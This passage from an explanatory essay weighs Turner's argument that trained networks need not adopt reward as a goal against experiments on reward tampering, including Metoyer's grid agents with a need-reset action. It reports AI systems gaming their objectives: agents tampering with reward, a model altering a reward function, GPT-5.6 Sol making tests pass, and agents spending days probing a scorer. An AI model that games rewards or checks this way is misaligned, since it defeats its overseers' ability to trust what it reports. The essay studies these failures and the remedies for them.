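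If Turner is right, Everitt and colleagues' first claim applies to a planner that maximises the reward it receives, and has little bearing on a network that reward has merely shaped. Uesato and colleagues had made the related point in 2020 that an agent's objective can't be inferred from its feedback alone, since two learning algorithms given the same feedback can behave differently. One of their agents tampered in 19% of episodes, and in 12% when its learning rule included a statistical correction.

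*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) found a more striking gap between planners and trained networks. An agent in a small grid had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It was also rewarded for relieving three artificial "needs" by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, and the reward at each step was the fall in the sum of their squares. That sum started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and could never go below zero, so an agent could collect at most 0.75 from relieving needs.

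Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. A planner would use it once or twice and still go to the goal, since finishing earned a total of at least 1.46 on every layout he checked and not finishing earned at most 0.75. But the trained agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the extra action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They didn't become addicted to the action either. They used it on between 6% and 27% of steps, while an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would use it on 14%. Their behaviour stayed close to random, probably because being able to reset the needs so easily removed the small rewards that would otherwise have led them to the key and the door.

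A penalty of 0.1 for each use restored the task in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only three. These are small networks in small grids, and the results did not support 9 of Metoyer's 23 preregistered hypotheses. But they make Turner's argument less reassuring. An agent that never adopts reward as its goal can still fail badly because it can alter its reward.

Paul Christiano, whose earlier proposal for agents guided by approval is the basis for Uesato and colleagues' method, replied to Turner in a comment on the essay. He argued that once a network understands its situation well enough, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will earn more reward than doing the task, wherever the two differ. Since training selects for policies that earn more reward, it should gradually favour choosing what is rewarded over doing the task.

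This reply depends on the network trying actions for which the two policies differ. If the rubbish robot never presses its own button, training can't strengthen that behaviour. With Opryshko and colleagues' robots, random movement hardly ever produced the false reward, and agents learned to cheat only after producing it by chance. A language model doesn't need such an accident, because it has been trained on text about scoring programs and reward functions and may try to change one at the first opportunity. Anthropic's model did so in a setting it had never trained in, although only after practice at lesser kinds of cheating.

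GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tests fits either account. The model was not being trained during the tests, so it had no reward to gain from cheating. It may have picked up a habit of making checks pass, as Turner's argument would suggest, or it may treat passing them as a goal. The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain as habit, because agents that already had a way to cheat spent days trying to work out how the scorer would respond to it. That looks like planning towards a particular result.

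Turner's argument is therefore most convincing for small networks that learn from scratch, and less so for language models that know what a scorer is and can pursue a plan for days. It also establishes only that reward need not become a network's goal, not what the goal will be instead. Treating those language models as planners that maximise their score seems a fair first approximation, though nobody has measured its error.

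The argument also affects which remedies could apply to language models. Everitt and colleagues make their planner safer by changing one subscript in its objective, but a language model's program has no line that states its objective. Decoupled approval and Modification-Considering Value Learning avoid this problem by controlling which actions and experiences training strengthens. Both could help whether or not reward ever becomes the network's goal, but the evidence for them so far comes from simulated rooms, grids and robots.
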